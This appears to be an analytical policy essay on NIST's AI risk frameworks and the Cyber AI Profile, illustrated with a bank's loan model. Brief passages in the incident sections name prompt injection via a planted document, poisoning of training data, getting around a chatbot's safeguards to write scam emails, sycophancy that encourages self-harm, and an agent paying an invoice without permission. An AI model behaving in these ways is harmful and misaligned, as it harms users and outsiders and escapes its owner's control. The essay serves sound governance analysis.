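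The third attraction is that the method fits the way companies already manage risk. In October 2026 NIST published a draft guide to managing all information-technology risks together, and NIST's *Revision Now Available for Public Comment* (2026) lists AI beside cybersecurity, privacy and supply chains. Executives would compare the risks in "financial, mission, and reputational terms" and divide the budget accordingly. This is a sensible way to bring AI risk to a board that already discusses the others. But it repeats the problem with third parties, because such a comparison may give almost no weight to 40 creditworthy people whom the bank wrongly refuses.

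### Objections and replies

Critics complain most often that the AI RMF contains no thresholds. NIST leaves risk tolerance to its users on the grounds that acceptable risk depends heavily on the setting and changes over time. Defenders can add that the CSF sets no thresholds either, and that others can supply them. Virginia has done so for its own agencies through its Office of Data Governance and Analytics, whose *AI Bias and Fairness Guidebook* is meant to leave an agency with fairness measures and limits for judging a supplier's system.

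Virginia's example shows that the gap can be filled, but an organisation or a government has to do it. A small bank using the CSF can take its threshold from a control that thousands of organisations already use, while one using the AI RMF has to write its own or find one that a government has written. NIST conceded that where the difficulty of setting a tolerance remains unresolved, a risk management framework may be "not yet readily applicable" to reducing harm from AI.

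NIST's response to weak measurement is that organisations should not wait for perfect tools. Measure 1.1 tells them to record the risks they cannot measure, and Measure 3.2 tells them to consider ways of tracking those risks anyway. NIST also warned that the lack of a measurement does not show that a risk is high or low. This is good advice for a bank that wants to do well, but a bank that doesn't can easily satisfy Measure 1.1 with a file note explaining that fairness is hard to measure. The Playbook suggests some protection, such as giving the testing to a separate team and comparing the system with human performance and simpler models.

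The objection about third parties is more serious, even though the AI RMF gives outsiders more attention than the CSF does. Measure 3.3 calls for ways to report problems and appeal decisions, Manage 1.4 for documenting the risks that remain for users, and Manage 4.3 for telling affected communities about errors. EPIC got little of what it wanted from the CSF but was much warmer about the AI RMF. Its *Framing the Risk Management Framework* interpreted the Measure function as urging companies to consider effects on civil liberties and to test regularly for fairness, safety and privacy.

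Listing those outcomes does not give a bank a reason to pursue them. NIST acknowledged that using the AI RMF alone will not "provide the appropriate incentives". A bank can leave Measure 3.3 out of its target profile, and a refused applicant would have no way of knowing. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act does give the applicant a right to learn the main reasons for the refusal, but the Act applies whether or not the bank uses a framework.

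## Extending the Cybersecurity Framework to AI systems

Since February 2025 NIST has been applying its cybersecurity guidance directly to AI. It is writing a CSF profile for AI, adapting the SP 800-53 catalogue of controls to AI systems, and planning changes to its guide for handling security incidents. None of these is final, so nobody can yet measure whether they prevent harm. But NIST's published drafts and workshop reports are good evidence of how much cybersecurity material it could reuse and which AI risks it set aside.

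### The Cyber AI Profile

The project began with NIST's *Cybersecurity and AI Workshop Concept Paper* (2025), released on 14 February. NIST took the view that AI creates new security problems but does not necessarily require a fundamentally different way of managing them. It proposed a community profile, which is a CSF profile for organisations with a shared concern. It also asked readers whether the profile should include failures in the design and implementation of AI. Including them would extend the profile beyond attacks to cases such as a loan model that turns down good borrowers because its developers trained it on poor data.

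NIST sketched several ways to connect the profile to its other frameworks. It could write three matching profiles, based on the CSF, the Privacy Framework and the AI RMF, or one CSF profile with references to related parts of the other two.

Participants at an April 2025 workshop agreed to start with the CSF, according to NIST's *Reflections from the First Cyber AI Profile Workshop*. They also asked for a separate part on sensitive data and for guidance on putting controls into practice. NIST did not add the part on data, probably because it was already writing a data-governance profile, but it began a new project on controls.

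NIST released a preliminary draft on 16 December 2025, after three online working sessions. ClearanceJobs' *NIST Releases New AI Cybersecurity Framework and It's Just the Beginning* (2025) reported, citing NIST, that more than 6,500 people in the project's "community of interest" had contributed. People join that community by filling in an online form, so the figure is probably a better measure of interest than of how many people shaped the text.

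Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, divided the subject into three focus areas:

- **Secure** is about protecting the AI that an organisation uses, including its models, training data and suppliers.
- **Defend** is about using AI for security work, such as picking out real attacks from a flood of alerts.
- **Thwart** is about preparing for attackers who use AI, for example to fake an executive's voice.

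The bank with the loan model would use Secure to stop an intruder from tampering with the model. It would find nothing designed for a model that refuses loans to the wrong people without having been attacked, because considerations beyond cybersecurity are out of scope.

### What the draft adds to one subcategory

The authors gave each of the CSF's 106 subcategories a proposed priority in each focus area. An organisation should typically deal with a 1 first and a 2 next. A 3 is "foundational", which means that it matters but may be less urgent. These are the scores for the first category under Govern, which concerns an organisation's circumstances:

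| Subcategory | What the organisation should understand | Secure | Defend | Thwart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV.OC-01 | Its own mission | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| GV.OC-02 | What stakeholders need and expect | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| GV.OC-03 | Its legal and contractual duties | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| GV.OC-04 | The services that others depend on it for | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| GV.OC-05 | The services that it depends on | 1 | 2 | 3 |

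For GV.OC-01, Megas and colleagues wrote only that standard cybersecurity practices apply, the phrase they use where they found nothing specific to AI. They added more to GV.OC-05, which a company meets under the CSF by knowing, for example, that it can't pay its staff if its cloud provider goes down. They warn that AI output is unpredictable, so users need to know a system's limits and the organisation needs guardrails and a backup plan.

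Under Secure, the organisation should identify which business results rely on AI and tell the teams concerned. Users should learn how the system makes decisions, how to recognise its mistakes and what to do about them. Under Defend, the organisation should do the same for its AI security tools, have people check their output and set a confidence threshold for acting on it. Under Thwart, ordinary practice is enough.

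In response, the bank might record that its lending depends on the model, warn loan officers about the applicants the model handles badly, and keep enough trained staff to decide loans by hand. Those steps would help with unintentional errors as well as attacks, so the advice is useful beyond its official scope. But GV.OC-05 doesn't help the bank decide what counts as a mistake.

Many of the other additions add items to lists that security teams already keep. A legal summary on Mondaq mentions inventories of models, agents and access keys, checks on the origin of training data as rigorous as those on hardware and software, and a named person responsible for an AI system's actions. A company that already lists its software under ID.AM-02 can add its models there.

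The priority scores are harder to rely on. The authors call scoring "a subjective exercise" based on observation and expertise. They meant to give a reason for every 1 and 2, but for GV.OC-02 under Thwart they proposed a 2 and wrote only that standard practices apply, so a reader can't tell why it ranks above the outcomes around it. The scores also don't reflect how hard an outcome is to achieve, so a firm can't tell from a column of 1s which outcome to pay for first.

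The draft's references also omit the AI RMF because the authors were waiting for NIST to finish revising it. For now, the profile doesn't refer users to the NIST framework that deals with fairness and harm to outsiders.

### What participants found missing

NIST held a second workshop in January 2026 and received more than 1,400 comments there and during the comment period. According to NIST, participants supported the profile but wanted it to include examples involving AI agents, worked cases such as the security of industrial machinery, guidance on testing AI systems, and a workbook that users could filter. They also wanted resources for carrying out the guidance, especially for smaller organisations. The lack of these resources is a serious gap because the profile assumes that readers already have a cybersecurity programme.

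Participants also asked NIST not to be too specific, since the technology changes quickly. Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2026), in *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop*, list the profile's stability over time among the main themes. It is hard to supply detailed examples in a text meant to last, but NIST could move the detail into a separate document, as it did with the AI RMF's Playbook.

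The request for help with testing will be harder to meet. Participants discussed performance metrics, certification and benchmarks as possible ways to help, but NIST's summary records no agreement on any of them. Eight years after version 1.0, CSF users were still asking for a way to measure implementation.

NIST held three more online sessions in April and May 2026, on changes to the profile, additions to its technical content, and its usability. In mid-November, NIST's project page, *Cyber SI Profile* (its new federal name), still gave the status as "Reviewing Comments" and listed no further draft. That was 21 months after the concept paper, whereas NIST wrote all of CSF 1.0 in 12 months under a fixed deadline.

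Outsiders also had to wait for a full record of the April 2025 workshop. NIST published a blog post soon afterward, but *Workshop Summary Report for "Cyber AI Profile" Hybrid Workshop #1* (Megas, Patrick and Snyder, 2026) did not come out until August 2026, long after the draft it was supposed to inform.

### Control overlays

NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Concept Paper and Slack Channel*, an August 2025 bulletin, attributes the project on control overlays to feedback at the first workshop. The overlays will select controls from SP 800-53 and explain how to apply them to AI. An organization might extend CM-2, the control on baseline configurations, to a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) so that a technician could check whether the model in use is the approved one.

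NIST proposed overlays for five uses: generative AI assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents working together, and developers' own security. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS* listed only two documents in early December 2026, the 2025 concept paper and an annotated outline of the overlay for predictive models. In the outline, NIST (2026) was still asking for comments on structure, level of detail and choice of controls.

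If NIST finishes the overlays, they will give users of AI the specific, testable controls that the AI RMF lacks. The CSF's method transfers well for this purpose because the catalogue of controls already exists.

However, the overlays protect only the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information and users. For the loan model, confidentiality means that thieves can't copy applicants' records, integrity means that nobody alters the data or the model without permission, and availability means that the system works when the bank needs it. If the developers trained the model on accurate records of past lending in which loan officers had favoured one group, the model would probably repeat the bias. An assessor could still pass every control, because the model would have lost none of these properties.

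NIST's *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2025) suggests that the overlay for developers could map security controls to a draft guide on managing the misuse of powerful models. Misuse hurts people outside the company, and security controls can help limit it, for example by restricting who has access to a model.

### Incidents with and without an attacker

The limits of the security approach became clearest in NIST's work on incidents, after the May 2026 workshop that led to its report IR 8621.

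Much of the discussion was about adapting tasks that security teams already perform. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* gives several examples. Tools that watch networks and logins may miss prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model reads. Investigators may be unable to reproduce an incident because an AI system can respond differently the second time. Vendors may hold the technical records, so participants wanted contracts to include audit rights and a duty to report incidents. According to MeriTalk, participants also saw a conflict between keeping users' prompts as evidence and protecting the private information in them. Investigators of ordinary breaches face similar problems with logs and suppliers, and can probably extend their methods to AI.

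Other incidents don't fit those methods, so NIST is considering splitting its revised guide into a Part A on cybersecurity incidents and a possible Part B on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

Part A can build on NIST's existing incident guidance, which *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) traces back to 1991. The current edition, which NIST finalised in April 2025, is a CSF community profile (NIST, 2025). Nelson, a computer scientist at NIST, noted that cases in which an AI system is the "victim or target" fit the working definition of an incident that NIST shares with CISA. ExecutiveGov reported that the October 2026 voluntary practices for AI training and evaluation also drew on the guidance.

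Part B has no comparable history in cybersecurity. In slides for the May workshop, NIST listed malfunctions such as hallucinations, which are confident false statements, and sycophancy, where a model flatters users to the point of encouraging delusions or self-harm. Both can happen without anyone breaking into a system. NIST has not committed to writing Part B and has set no deadline for it.

### AI as the target and AI as the source of harm

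Four things that could go wrong at the bank fall in different places under this plan:

| Event | Role of the AI system | Likely place in NIST's plan |
|---|---|---|
| An intruder alters the training data so that the model approves accomplices | Target | Part A |
| An applicant hides instructions in a document that an AI agent reads | Target | Part A |
| A criminal gets the bank's chatbot to write scam emails | Tool | Part B, or Part A if the criminal gets round the chatbot's safeguards |
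| The model refuses creditworthy people from one group more often | Source of the harm | Part B, if anywhere |

A security team knows roughly how to respond to altered training data. Participants at the April 2025 workshop suggested going back to the last version of the model known to be good. That doesn't fix unfair refusals if the model has been unfair since its first release, because no good version exists. Security monitoring also doesn't raise an alert when a model works as its developers built it to.

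*AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) gives some idea of how much lies outside the security approach. Brennen works at In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for American intelligence agencies. In-Q-Tel's 2021 analysis covered 169 AI incidents that the media had reported since 1988, and 95% of them involved no attacker. Examples of unintentional failure include discrimination, user error and data drift, in which the world changes and a model's training data no longer describes it.

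The finding that 95% of incidents had no attacker is too old to describe AI in 2026, because the incidents all happened before ChatGPT. Newspapers are also more likely to hear about an offensive chatbot than about the quiet theft of a model. But even if the share of incidents involving an attacker had grown tenfold, half would still have none.

Misuse is harder to classify. At the same workshop, McGregor (2026) argued in *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* that misuse becomes a security matter when a model has guardrails. Under this rule, a security incident occurs when a user gets a company's hosted model to fulfil a request it is not supposed to fulfil. The rule is practical because the company already has a policy to enforce. However, a company could reduce its count of security incidents by forbidding less, so comparing companies on that count would favour the most permissive ones.

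Supporters of the security approach can fairly object that it has always covered insiders too. Employers limit staff access, keep logs and investigate abuse. Participants in the January workshop thought that cybersecurity could help with the "insider threats posed by AI", and an agent that pays an invoice without permission is a good example. The agent causes the harm, but the company can respond much as it would to a payment by a dishonest clerk, by checking permissions and records.

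That works because the agent broke a rule its owner had set, and security controls separate what the owner has authorised from what it has not. The bank authorised its loan model to refuse people, and every refusal went through the approved system. A dispute over those refusals concerns whether the bank should have given the model that authority, or used it in that way, and the bank is a party to the dispute. Access controls and logs can supply evidence for resolving the dispute, but they can't resolve it themselves.

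### How much has transferred

The security part has transferred with little difficulty so far. Participants chose the CSF as their starting point, its 106 outcomes gave the draft its structure, and Megas and colleagues found existing practice sufficient in many places. Some of that ease may be misleading, because for several entries under Thwart they had no AI-specific references and were waiting for suggestions. In those entries, "standard practices apply" could mean either that they looked and found nothing new or that the research did not yet exist.

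The Cyber AI Profile does not test whether the framework works for AI risks outside cybersecurity. NIST asked in February 2025 whether to include design and implementation failures, and by December it had confined the profile to cybersecurity. There were good reasons for this, since security teams seldom know how to judge a lending model and the AI RMF already covers the other harms. But a board may see a completed profile and assume that the company has dealt with AI risk in general. Restoring the references to the AI RMF would be an easy way to make that mistake less likely.

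Part B would be the first real trial of cybersecurity's incident methods on harms that can occur without an attacker, though it may be a narrow one. In its May slides, NIST described the scope as harm "particularly to national security and public safety", so harm to people wrongly refused a loan would be a low priority.

Others may investigate such failures before NIST writes any guidance. In September 2026 Senator Edward Markey introduced a bill to create a five-member federal board that would investigate major cybersecurity incidents and emerging risks from AI. The board would have no regulatory power, but its findings could give companies a shared record of how AI systems fail.

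Before it drafts Part B, NIST could also learn from the tabletop exercises it already plans, in which staff talk through an imaginary incident. In one, it could give incident teams from 20 banks the same file on a loan model with unequal refusal rates and ask each whether an incident had occurred, when it began and who should be told. Teams given a file on stolen passwords would probably agree on most of those answers. If the teams disagreed about the loan model, NIST would need to define a malfunction before advising anyone on how to respond to one.
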